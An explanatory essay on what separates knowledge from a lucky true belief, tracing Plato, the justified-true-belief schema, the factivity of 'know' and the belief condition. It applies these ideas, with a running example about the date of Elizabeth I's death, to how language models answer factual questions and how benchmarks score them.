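# Knowledge versus belief: when a right answer counts as known

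## Knowing, believing and guessing the right answer

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, is how knowing something differs from merely being right about it. Suppose three people are asked what year Queen Elizabeth I of England died. The first learned the date at school and remembers it. The second is sure it was 1603, but only because a fortune-teller said so. The third has no idea and writes 1603 to fill a blank on a quiz sheet. All three are right, but the third is guessing and the second has a belief that happens to be true. It is natural to say that only the first knows the date. Philosophers have found it hard to explain exactly what makes a right answer knowledge.

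The problem used to concern only people, but it now also arises for language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer all kinds of questions, and the models' answers can also be right for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason.

### Knowing that, knowing how and knowing a person

Propositional knowledge, the kind at issue here, is knowing that something is the case. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. Many reports of such knowledge do not contain the word "that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), revised in January 2026, gives the example of knowing who won an election, which a person does by knowing the proposition that answers the question. Knowing when Elizabeth died therefore means knowing that she died in 1603.

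Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing that something is true. Barnett points out in the open textbook chapter *The Analysis of Knowledge* that someone can memorise an aeroplane's whole manual and still not know how to fly it, because flying takes practice. Philosophers dispute whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Knowing a person or place is different from both. Plato knew his teacher, Socrates, and Athens, where he lived. He knew many things about Homer but did not know him, because Homer had died long before.

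Unlike the other kinds of knowledge, propositional knowledge can also be passed from one person to another by telling or by argument. No description of a strawberry, for example, can replace tasting one. Propositional knowledge therefore matters most when someone asks a factual question.

Even "knows that" has a loose use. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from John Hawthorne, a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may want only the number who answer "Vienna", however they came by the answer. Some epistemologists accept this as a real but weak sense of the word, and others call it loose talk. Most of those who accept it agree that there is also a stronger sense, which requires more than a right answer, and this is the sense they try to explain.

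### The road to Larissa and the jury

Two stories in Plato's dialogues introduce the problem. In the *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates and Meno have agreed that only a person with knowledge can guide others rightly, but Socrates begins to doubt this. He compares a man who knows the road to Larissa, a town in northern Greece, with a man who has never been there and does not know the way, but has a right opinion about which road it is. Both men would lead their parties to Larissa. Meno objects that the man who knows will always succeed, while the man with the right opinion will succeed only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second man will be right for as long as his opinion is right.

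Meno wonders why people prize knowledge more than right opinion, and even why the two count as different things. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move and would run away unless tied down. True opinions slip out of the mind until a person ties them down by working out the reason why, and then they become knowledge. Whether or not this explains why knowledge is worth more, it places the difference in working out the reason rather than in reaching Larissa. Socrates admits that he is only conjecturing about the rest, but he counts the fact that right opinion and knowledge differ among the few things he would claim to know.

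In Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1921), Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true opinion, and Socrates replies that the work of lawyers proves him wrong. Speakers in an Athenian court had to finish before a water-clock ran out. Socrates argues that nobody could teach the jurors the truth about a robbery that had no eyewitnesses in so short a time, but a skilled speaker could still persuade them. If the speaker persuades them of what really happened, they hold a true opinion and reach the correct verdict. But they have relied on hearsay about something that a person can know only by having seen it, so they have judged correctly without knowledge. True opinion and knowledge therefore cannot be the same.

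The passage gives two explanations of what the jurors lack: they did not see the crime, and the clock left no time to teach them properly. According to Tamer Nawar, who defends the passage, even scholars who discuss it in detail often find it grossly inconsistent and attribute this to careless writing. Which explanation we accept matters for any question about the distant past. Nobody alive saw Elizabeth die, so if knowing the year of her death requires having seen it, no one today knows it, including historians, whereas if it requires proper teaching, a good book may be enough.

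Theaetetus now remembers hearing a better definition, that knowledge is true opinion accompanied by reason, or by an account in other translations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* explains that the dialogue rejects each definition in turn and ends in an impasse.

### Justified true belief

The definition that Theaetetus remembers, true opinion with an account, resembles the formula from which most modern discussions start. On that formula, a person knows a proposition if and only if all of the following hold:

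1. the proposition is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person's belief in it is justified.

This is the justified-true-belief schema. It is a strong claim because "if and only if" makes meeting all three conditions both necessary and sufficient for knowledge. Belief here means outright belief, which is taking the proposition to be true rather than finding it fairly likely. "Justified" means roughly that the believer has good grounds, whether or not they have ever had to defend the belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, few people have ever justified their belief that five plus five equals ten. Plato's jurors plainly meet the first two conditions, so the schema agrees with Socrates about them only if they fail the third.

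In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier argued in a three-page article that a person can meet all three conditions and still not know. Textbooks often present this as the overthrow of an ancient doctrine, though most historians who have looked for that doctrine have not found it. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Knowledge* says philosophers had accepted the schema for over 2,000 years, and Barnett says 2,400.

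Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the period held that knowing is not a kind of believing. John Cook Wilson, for example, held that a man who knows something does not believe it. As late as 1949, A. D. Woozley called the strict separation of knowledge from belief "the traditional view" and traced it to Plato, though he rejected it himself.

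According to Verhaegh, the schema took shape in Britain and America after the Second World War. A. J. Ayer proposed something close to it in a 1947 lecture. In 1952 Norman Malcolm, who taught Gettier at Cornell, argued for a condition like the third with a story about a walk, in which you say that there will be water in a certain gorge, and there is. If you had no particular reason for saying so, people will say that you thought so and were right. If you said it because it rained three days ago and the stream usually runs at least that long after rain, they will be inclined to say that you knew.

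*The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* (Dutant, 2015) traces how a proposal of the 1940s and 1950s came to be called traditional. Roderick Chisholm, one of the philosophers Gettier criticised, put the schema forward as his own suggestion in the 1950s, called it "common" in 1966 and "traditional" by 1977. An encyclopedia entry of 1960 still described the traditional view as a different one, on which knowledge is an infallible state of mind. By 1967 another encyclopedia described the schema as the traditional analysis and Gettier as the person who refuted it. The reading of Plato changed in the same period. Gettier's own footnote cautiously described Plato as "perhaps accepting" such a definition in the *Meno*, and Verhaegh finds that scholars had begun to read the dialogues this way only in the mid-1950s.

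The historians agree less about what came before. Dutant thinks that almost all Western philosophers until about 1950 took knowledge to be belief with a special mark that only true beliefs can have and that an attentive person can always recognise. Descartes's "clear and distinct" ideas are the model. Antognazza (2020), in *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief*, draws on a tradition in which knowledge is not a kind of belief. At most one of these accounts can be complete, and Dutant presents his as a bold hypothesis, given only in outline. The claim that the schema was not the traditional view is better supported. Le Morvan (2024), in *More on knowledge before Gettier*, lists Antognazza and Dutant as allies in making it, and the only alleged statements of the schema that Dutant knows of from before the mid-twentieth century are in Plato, Kant and Russell.

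So the schema does not have a long history to support it. It is still a useful checklist, because most epistemologists today think that each of its conditions is necessary for knowledge, though others may be necessary too.

### How a language model answers

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. During training, the network processes a very large amount of data, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A language model's basic task is to predict the next fragment of a text. When a user types a question, the model computes how probable each possible next fragment is, the software selects one, often with an element of chance, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The same question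 can therefore produce different answers. If the model has only the question to work with, the answer comes from whatever training left in the weights, which the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls "parametric memory". Developers can also connect a model to a search engine, a document store or a calculator, whose results go into the text that the model continues. The answer may then follow the retrieved document or the weights, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines what happens when the two conflict. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

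Researchers who test these models use the word "know" in their own way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking each question eight times. They asked about every fact in both directions, for example which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis played its first concert, with two phrasings for each direction. In their sense, a model "knows" a fact if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions are right. On a simpler test, which gave the models the original passage up to the missing name or date, the best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer the separate questions without intermediate steps.

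This standard is stricter than counting the students who say "Vienna", because one lucky answer does not meet it. It still requires only right answers, as Calderon and colleagues define it by observable behaviour, without reference to belief or justification.

### Four systems and one date

In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford imagined someone being asked in a history quiz what year Queen Elizabeth I died. We can ask four question-answering systems the same question.

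- One system answers 1558, the year in which Elizabeth came to the throne.
- Another picks a year at random between 1501 and 1700, with every year equally likely, and happens to pick 1603.
- Another works the date out. It starts from 1553, which is the year Elizabeth's half-sister Mary became queen, and adds fifty years for the length of the reign. The starting point is five years too early and the reign five years too long, so the result is 1603.
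- The remaining system searches a collection of documents, finds a sound historical record that gives the year as 1603, and answers from that.

Three of the four systems give the right year, and an examiner who saw only the years would give those three the same mark, just as a traveller who reaches Larissa has no complaint about the guide. More than one of them may know that Elizabeth died in 1603, or none may. The system that miscalculated can at least show its working. The system that read the record has only hearsay, as Plato's jurors did, though from a better source. It is also not obvious that any of these programs has beliefs, which the schema requires for knowledge.

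## Truth: why a false answer is never known

Of the four systems asked when Queen Elizabeth I died, the one that answers 1558 is the easiest to judge. It does not know when she died, because she did not die in 1558. How it arrived at the answer makes no difference. We might say it had good grounds if it copied the year from an excellent encyclopedia that contained a misprint, but we would not say it knew the answer.

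The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most epistemologists find it overwhelmingly plausible that nobody can know a falsehood. The philosopher Allan Hazlett notes in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge* that textbooks usually just call this obvious. The claim still needs an argument, because people sometimes say that someone "knew" something that turned out to be false.

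### "She knows it, but it is false"

The usual argument starts from a contrast between "believe" and "know". "She believes that Elizabeth died in 1558, but that is false" is an ordinary report of a mistake, but "She knows that Elizabeth died in 1558, but that is false" sounds like a contradiction. Linguists call "know" a factive verb, meaning that using it implies that what follows is true. "Realise", "discover" and "learn" are also factive.

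The implication usually remains when the speaker adds "not". In *A Linguistic Framework for Knowledge, Belief, and Veridicality Judgment*, Giannakidou and Mari (2021) note that someone who says that Mary doesn't know that Ariadne read *War and Peace* still implies that Ariadne read it. They also contrast "know" with words such as "must" and "may". You can say that a man must be at home and add that you are not entirely sure, but it is odd to add this after saying that you know he is at home.

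The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this as an objection to the truth condition, although it looks like further support for it. He agreed that nobody can literally say "He knows that p, and it is false that p", where p stands for any proposition, but he disputed the reason. One possible explanation is that knowing p entails p, so nobody can know it unless it is true. Another is that a person who says "he knows that p" merely lets the hearer understand that they accept p themselves. Cohen preferred the second explanation because of what happens in negative sentences and questions. In one of Hazlett's examples, two friends watching football wonder why their neighbour Melissa has not joined them, and one asks whether she knows that the game has started. He takes for granted that it has, but his question cannot entail this, because a question is neither true nor false. Linguists call what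 a speaker takes for granted in this way a presupposition. If presupposition explains the question, it may also explain why "she knows it, but it is false" sounds wrong.

The implication also doesn't always hold when the sentence is negated. Suppose a gambler places an unusually large bet on 27 at roulette, and an onlooker says, "She doesn't know that it's going to land on 27." The remark can be true wherever the ball lands. The contradiction test therefore shows that people who say "she knows" normally accept the proposition themselves. This fits the view that only truths are known, but does not prove it.

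### What everyone knew about ulcers

Hazlett's challenge, first made in the 2010 article "The Myth of Factive Verbs", rests on sentences that seem to use "know" for something false. Until the early 1980s doctors blamed ulcers on stress, and then two Australian doctors proved that a bacterial infection causes them. Readers do not find it absurd to say that everyone knew that stress caused ulcers until the two doctors proved otherwise. People might also say that everyone knew Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 American presidential election, until she lost. Hazlett also imagines a doctor in 1995 who complains to a colleague that in medical school she "learned that stress causes ulcers", although "learn" is supposed to be factive too.

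One reply is that such remarks are exaggerations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists would treat "I knew that Clinton was going to win" as an exaggeration by someone who felt as sure as people feel when they know. Another reply is that the speaker has briefly taken up someone else's point of view, which the philosopher Richard Holton called protagonist projection. The writer on ulcers describes the world of 1975 as it looked to people then, much as a novelist takes a character's point of view.

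In *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, Buckwalter tested the second reply with five experiments in which people paraphrased sentences of this kind. In the first, participants read the sentence about ulcers and chose whether its opening meant "Everyone thought they knew" or "Everyone really did know". Buckwalter concludes from all five that the troublesome uses are not literal. The choice was crude, since the word "really" may have pushed people towards a stricter reading, but the result fits the way most people explain such remarks when challenged.

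Hazlett's own explanation of the ordinary cases is that saying "she knows that p" usually suggests that p is true without literally saying so. His critics John Turri and Savas Tsohatzidis object that a speaker can normally cancel a mere suggestion, but cannot cancel this one, since "I know it's a local train, but it isn't" makes no sense. Hazlett answers with an example from Matt Weiner to show that speakers cannot always cancel their suggestions. Sarah is standing in a crowded train and tells Alice, who is sprawled across two seats, that she is curious whether Alice could physically make room. If Sarah adds that she is only curious, she is still rudely telling Alice to move. But the two cases do not seem very alike, because Sarah's addition is sarcastic, while the remark about the local train is baffling.

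Hazlett's main target is the practice of drawing conclusions about knowledge from how people use the word "knows", but he grants that the truth condition is plausible as a claim about knowledge itself. He also suggests that truth may be a precondition of ignorance. Nobody can be ignorant of the fact that Elizabeth died in 1558, because there is no such fact. *Mythology of the Factive*, a reply to Hazlett, proposes a possible distinction between knowing something and knowing that it is true. A person who says that everyone in 1975 knew that stress caused ulcers would hardly add that everyone knew it was true. If the distinction holds, Hazlett's challenge poses little threat here.

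### An argument from knowing whether

If the behaviour of the word cannot settle the matter, an argument that does not depend on it would be useful. *Proof that Knowledge Entails Truth* offers one with three premises:

1. Anyone who knows that something is so knows whether or not it is so.
2. If something is not so, then anyone who knows whether or not it is so knows that it is not.
3. Nobody knows that something is so while also knowing that it is not.

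Suppose that a pupil called Ann knows that Elizabeth died in 1558. By premise 1, Ann knows whether or not Elizabeth died in 1558. Elizabeth did not die then, so by premise 2 Ann knows that she did not. Ann then knows both that Elizabeth died in 1558 and that she did not, which premise 3 rules out. So Ann does not know that Elizabeth died in 1558. The argument does not depend on Ann or on the date, so it applies to every person and every falsehood.

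*Proof that Knowledge Entails Truth* gives two reasons for premise 3 that do not assume that knowledge requires truth. First, knowing requires outright belief, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of a proposition and equally sure of its negation. Some philosophers, however, think that a mind can hold separate fragments of belief that conflict. Second, in standard logic a contradiction entails every proposition. If people are in a position to know what they know to follow from things they know, then someone who knew both a proposition and its negation would be in a position to know any proposition, however absurd. That principle about what people are in a position to know is controversial.

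Someone who takes the sentence about ulcers literally would do better to dispute premise 1. In 1975 everyone "knew" that stress caused ulcers, but it would be strange to say that they knew whether stress caused ulcers. Rejecting the premise, however, means accepting a kind of knowledge that does not enable someone to answer the corresponding yes-or-no question. For anyone interested in right answers, that is a good reason to set aside this loose use of "know".

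A few philosophers want to weaken the truth condition instead. Turri and Buckwalter now hold that a proposition need only be approximately true for someone to know it, and they report an experiment with ordinary speakers that they take as support. The proposal has some appeal for measurements. If a teacher says that Elizabeth reigned for 44 years, leaving out some four months, few people would deny that the teacher knows how long she reigned. But this could also be because the teacher knows the true proposition that she reigned for about 44 years. The proposal looks worse for the year of her death. An answer of 1604 is off by only one year in four centuries, but a pupil who gives it still does not know when she died.

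### Vouching for an answer

Robert Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, approaches the truth condition by asking what people do when they say that someone else knows something. In Brandom's account, being committed to a proposition means standing behind it, so that others can ask you to defend or withdraw it. Someone who says that Ann knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 attributes to Ann both a commitment to that proposition and an entitlement to it, which corresponds to justification. The speaker also commits themselves to the proposition.

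Brandom illustrates the difference with a candle. You are standing in a dark room and seem to see a candle ten feet away. Unlike you, I know that there is a mirror five feet in front of you with nothing behind it. I can agree that you believe there is a candle ten feet away and have good reason to, but I cannot say that you know it, because then I would have to believe it too.

So a grader who marks an answer "known" vouches for its truth. A grader who writes "she answered 1603" or "she is sure that it was 1603" describes only the pupil, but one who writes "she knows that it was 1603" also makes a claim about when Elizabeth died. If historians later concluded that Elizabeth died in another year, the grader would have to withdraw the mark, however well the pupil had studied. When a computer program compares answers with a list and prints "known", the responsibility lies with the people who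 wrote the list or who publish the results as a measure of knowledge, not with the program.

A grader who says that Ann knows the date endorses it, but that endorsement does not make the date true, so knowledge does not depend on who is assessing it. Two graders who disagree about the date will disagree about whether Ann knows it, and each will be consistent. But each is committed to a claim about when Elizabeth died, and they cannot both be right. Brandom thinks that comparing and correcting one another's commitments allows people to treat them as views of a reality that does not depend on any of them.

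Keeping truth apart from justification also answers a familiar sceptical argument. The sceptic claims that because nobody who knows can be wrong, good grounds must rule out all possibility of error. No grounds do this, the sceptic concludes, so nobody knows anything. Brandom holds that what a person knows must be true, but their grounds need not guarantee its truth. Elizabeth's death in 1603 was not inevitable, since she nearly died of smallpox in 1562, but people can still know that she died in 1603.

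### Truth and the answer key

A claim can be true even if nobody can establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that you flip and never check, which may have landed heads even if nobody can ever tell. A claim can also be widely accepted and false, as when nearly every doctor accepted that stress caused ulcers. An answer key is only a record of what its writers took to be true. So when Calderon and colleagues counted a model as "knowing" a fact if most of its answers were right, they were relying on their reference answers to be right.

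Even a correct answer key can mislead, because it is propositions that are true or false, and a key usually contains only words or numbers. Elizabeth died on 24 March 1603 as we now count years. In England at that time the year began on 25 March, so for her subjects it was the last day of 1602. An English clerk who recorded her death under 1602 was correct, and expressed the same proposition that we express with "1603". In France, which had already adopted the Gregorian calendar, the date was 3 April 1603.

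A pupil today who writes "1602" without mentioning the old calendar gives a false answer, even though the clerk's identical entry was true. One who writes "1602, by the calendar then in use in England" is right, but a program that looks only for "1603" will mark the answer wrong. A system that searches old documents also gives a false answer if it repeats the clerk's "1602" to a modern reader without explanation.

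Answer keys can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 research-level calculations in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems, along with solutions that were not publicly available as far as the researchers knew. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, ended up with 49 right answers. Its score was lower at first because several of these answers did not match the experts' solutions. When the researchers examined the mismatches with the experts, they found subtle errors in the solutions. Every corrected solution matched the model's answer, so those answers had been true even when they were marked wrong.

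The mismatches prompted the researchers to look again. If an expert and a model had made the same error, their answers would have matched and the error might have gone unnoticed. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found that two of their problems did not fully specify which conventions to use. They allowed for the different conventions the systems had chosen, as a fair marker would for someone who dated Elizabeth's death by the old calendar and said so.

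A wrong mark can have other causes too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited cases from several physics benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They first checked whether the problem was well posed and the reference solution correct, and if not, they recorded a benchmark error. On two of the benchmarks they repaired faulty problems where they could, for example by stating a convention the original question had left out. If the problem and reference solution were sound, they worked out whether the model's answer was right, allowing for equivalent formulas and other reasonable conventions. A right answer meant the grader had made an error, and a wrong one meant the model had, which is the only one of the three errors that counts against the truth of an answer.

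Some questions have a right answer that changes. "When is the deadline to register to vote?" refers to a different deadline at each election, so the sentence that answered it correctly in 2024 may be false in 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that American registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct and change with every election cycle. The old answer is still true of the old election, but it doesn't answer the voter's question, and a voter who relies on it can miss a deadline.

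NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections. In October, 13.9 percent of their answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Anthropic's Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface. The group behind the study said that a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results. The 13.9 percent includes both answers that were once true and answers that never were, and a voter who believes either kind of answer about a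 registration deadline does not know the deadline.

### Whether language models treat "know" as factive

Researchers have also tested whether language models treat truth as a requirement for knowledge. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models 13,000 questions of 13 kinds. The questions placed true and false sentences in short exchanges. In some, a user says "I know that p" and asks whether p is true. In others, the user says "I believe that p" and asks whether the user believes it. The models answered 86 percent of the questions correctly when the sentences were true, but did much worse when they were false.

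The models' most striking mistakes concerned belief. If a user says they believe something false and then asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes. The models often corrected the falsehood instead of answering, in effect treating truth as a requirement for belief, when only knowledge requires it. They were right about other people's beliefs 80.7 percent of the time, but about the user's own only 54.4 percent.

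Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a robust grasp of the link between knowledge and truth, but their scores are limited evidence for this. They did not score cases in which a user claims to know something false, where a model has to either trust the user's claim or reject it. When the claim is true, a model may say so because the user claims to know it or because the model learned it in training. A cleaner test would use facts that no model could have encountered before. For example, "Mary knows that her brother's bicycle is green" implies that the bicycle is green, whereas "Mary believes that her brother's bicycle is green" does not.

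The journal version of the study, which covered 24 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) announced it that November. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the most recent models were more than 90 percent reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but still had trouble with sentences that began "I believe that". OpenAI's GPT-4o acknowledged users' true beliefs 98.2 percent of the time and their false ones only 64.4 percent of the time. These figures are historical, since GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is several generations behind the models of late 2026.

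## Belief: whether the answerer must stand behind the answer

Three of the four systems correctly gave 1603 as the year of Elizabeth's death. But according to the justified-true-belief schema, knowing an answer requires believing it. This condition seems natural. A pupil who reads in a textbook that Elizabeth died in 1603, but thinks the book is wrong, can repeat the date without knowing that Elizabeth died then.

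Some apparent exceptions are only figures of speech. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter comes home to find that his house has burned down and says, "I don't believe it." He then phones his insurance company, which would be hard to explain if he didn't believe it. People also say "I don't believe it, I know it", which seems to fit John Cook Wilson's view that someone who knows something does not believe it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, compare this with "I don't have some of the money, I have all of the money." Anyone who has all of the money also has some of it, so the speaker only means that "some" would be an understatement.

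### Radford's quiz-taker

Colin Radford's example is harder to explain away. Jean is certain that he doesn't know any English history. When someone asks him for dates anyway, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, he gets many of them right, though he feels that he is guessing. His success surprises him, and he concludes that he did know some English history. Radford agrees, and thinks Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not believe it.

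Jean seems not to believe his answer because he thinks it is a guess and does not trust it. Crispin Sartwell, for one, holds that a guess is not a belief. Jean seems to know the answer because someone who was only guessing would not get so many dates right. He must have learned them once and still remember them, and as Radford later put it, "He remembers, so he knows."

Some critics deny that Jean knows the date. His schooling explains why he says 1603, but he is unaware of having learned it, so as far as he can tell, he has no more reason to say 1603 than 1601. These critics conclude that he lacks justification, but that depends on whether a person has to be aware of their grounds. Others say that Jean does tacitly believe the date, but doesn't think his belief amounts to knowledge. David Armstrong suggested that someone in this position might even hold two conflicting beliefs, that Elizabeth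 died in 1603 and that she did not.

Armstrong mainly replied that the case is too unclear to test a theory, and that philosophers should first build their theory on better evidence. Radford answered that perhaps the case was clear, and that philosophers who could not see this had learned the schema from too narrow a range of examples. If he was right, people with no training in philosophy should agree with him more readily.

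### What people say about Kate

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested this prediction with a new version of the story. Kate has studied hard for a history exam, and a few hours before it she recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death to a friend. The last question is about that date. Before she can recall it, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, can't remember the date, decides she will have to guess, and writes 1603.

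Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked thirty passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin whether Kate, a character in a story, knew that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and asked another thirty whether she believed it. They did the same with four other stories about people whose behaviour or feelings don't match their information.

| Character | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
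|---|---|---|
| Kate, who panics in the exam | 87% | 37% |
| Jamie, who has just seen a film about aliens hatching in taps and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet, a professor who has good evidence that student athletes are as able as others but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| Ben, who has read that a bridge is closed and absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
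| Tim, who explains away every sign of his wife's affair | 87% | 67% |

The differences for Ben and Tim were not statistically significant. The difference for Kate was large, and it does not seem to arise merely because people avoid the weaker word "believe" when they could say "know". When Kate wrote 1613, a wrong answer that she could not have known, only 27 percent said that she believed it. Another group of participants was asked whether, in general, someone can know something without believing it, and 21 out of 40 said yes.

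Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel want to show that Radford's judgement is common, so that philosophers who think knowledge requires belief have to argue for that view. They don't think a survey can settle the matter. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) presents four more studies to support the demand for an argument.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also offer an explanation from Gilbert Ryle, that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to think and act in a certain way. People can have a capacity without the matching tendency, like a juggler who can keep six balls in the air but usually drops one. Kate has the capacity to give the right date because she has retained what she learned. But during that last minute she doesn't think or act much like someone who takes the date to be 1603. On this account, she clearly knows that the date is 1603, but it is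 unclear whether she believes it.

### Belief in a blank mind

Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate does believe it, in the sense that matters. They distinguish occurrent belief, which is a thought someone is consciously endorsing, from dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind for endorsement. Most adults know that seven plus five is twelve, even while they are asleep. If knowledge required occurrent belief, people would know almost nothing at any given moment. It must therefore require dispositional belief, which Kate has. Her panic only masks that belief, as packing masks a glass's fragility by keeping the glass from breaking when something hits it.

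Rose and Schaffer repeated the survey, this time putting both questions to the same people. Of 35 participants, 18 said Kate knew the date and did not believe it, which supports the original result. The researchers then changed the belief question, explaining that it asked whether Kate "still held the information in her mind even if she could not access it". With this change, 28 of 46 participants said she both knew and believed, and 9 said she knew without believing.

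That explanation accounts for much of the result by itself. It defines believing as holding information in mind, and anyone who thinks that Kate knows the date can hardly deny that she holds it in mind. Another version was fairer because it did not explain the word "believe". It added a classmate, Dave, who had studied as much as Kate but was sleeping through the exam. Participants were first asked about Dave, and 83 percent said he believed that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. When they were then asked about Kate, 25 of 53 said that she both knew and believed, and another 10 said that she knew without believing. So the context does change how people understand "believe", but a substantial minority still sided with Radford.

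Masking also explains Kate better than it explains Jean. Once Kate's panic passes, she will give the date with confidence. Jean's doubt comes from a settled opinion that he knows no English history, and he might have distrusted the date for the rest of his life if nobody had told him his results. We can say he believes the date only if belief is just stored information that guides a person's answers, whatever the person thinks of them.

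### Weak belief and outright belief

Belief also varies in strength. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue that the everyday notion of belief is weak, and that people need less evidence to believe something than to assert it. Part of their case is linguistic. It is natural to say "I believe it was 1603, but I'm not sure," and someone who says "I don't believe it was 1558" usually means they believe it was some other year. Strong expressions such as "certain" don't work this way, since someone who is not certain it was 1558 need not be certain it wasn't.

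Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that other everyday expressions for belief fail these tests. For example, it sounds odd to say that Ann is convinced that it was 1603 but isn't sure. Ordinary speech may therefore have both a strong and a weak notion of belief. The weak one may explain a result about Kate. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked whether she thought that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 percent said yes, about twice as many as when the word was "believed". They suspect that some people took "think" to mean something like "guess" or "suspect".

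The schema requires outright belief, which Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, argues is different from even a very high degree of confidence. Lottie holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with one winner. She believes that her ticket has a 99.99 percent chance of losing, and she bets accordingly, but she carefully avoids forming a belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. Lottie was not mistaken about anything, because the chance was exactly what she took it to be. She would have been mistaken if her confidence had amounted to a belief that the ticket would lose, so she had the confidence without the belief.

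Williamson suggests that believing something outright involves being disposed to rely on it when deciding what to do. Lottie relies on the proposition that her ticket will probably lose, not that it will lose. How far people will rely on something also depends on what is at stake, and they sometimes rely on things they don't believe. For example, engineers calculate with Newton's mechanics, which they know is strictly false, because it is close enough for their purposes.

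By this standard, Kate does not clearly have an outright belief during her last minute. She writes 1603 because she has no better answer. If she had to have the date carved on a monument at that moment, she would surely want to look it up first. Jean would want to look it up at any time. If knowledge requires outright belief, Jean doesn't know when Elizabeth died, however well he has retained the date. If stored information is enough, he may know it, but then the belief condition requires very little. Defenders of the condition can keep it, but they have to choose between these two versions.

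### Commitment without belief

The philosopher Nicholas Tebben rejects the belief condition. He starts from eliminative materialism, the hypothesis that neuroscience explains human behaviour so much better than psychology that scientists should stop talking of beliefs and desires, as chemists stopped talking of phlogiston. If the hypothesis is true, there are no beliefs. Tebben thinks scientific research could in principle show that it is true. Scientists who investigate something well and arrive at the truth gain knowledge, so people could come to know that there are no beliefs. But if knowing required believing, nobody could know this, because it can be true only if nobody believes anything. Tebben concludes that knowing does not require believing. It can't require some other psychological state instead, because research might show that this state doesn't exist either.

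Tebben thinks a person who knows something must be properly committed to its truth. He takes the idea of commitment from Brandom, and both mean a status that determines what a person may and must do, rather than a feeling or a state of mind. Someone who sells a car must hand it over, however they feel about it, and may not sell it unless they own it. Similarly, someone who commits themselves to the proposition that Elizabeth died in 1603 must treat it as true, and may not commit themselves to it without evidence. Commitments must also be voluntary, since wedding vows made at gunpoint don't bind anyone.

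One could instead conclude that if there are no beliefs, there is no knowledge either. Tebben finds this unacceptable, because a discovery in neuroscience would then prove the sceptic right. But his premise that good science yields knowledge is secure only for the world as we take it to be, in which scientists have beliefs. His argument also needs the premise to hold in a world without beliefs, and someone who thinks that knowledge requires belief has no reason to grant that.

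Tebben also argues that research could not show that there are no commitments. He says that answering a question means committing oneself to the answer, so anyone who concluded that there are no commitments would refute themselves. This is a good argument, but it shows only that nobody could consistently reach that conclusion.

Ordinary cases are a harder test for the proposal. A dog can know where its bowl is, but it cannot take on obligations. A spokesman might announce, on excellent evidence, that a dam is safe, but privately be unable to believe it. He has made a commitment that his evidence supports, so Tebben apparently has to say that he knows the dam is safe, which some people would accept and others would not. Jean raises a different difficulty because he offers 1603 only as a guess and doesn't undertake to treat it as true, so on Tebben's account he doesn't know it. Tebben and Radford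 both deny that knowledge requires belief, but they need different examples to show it.

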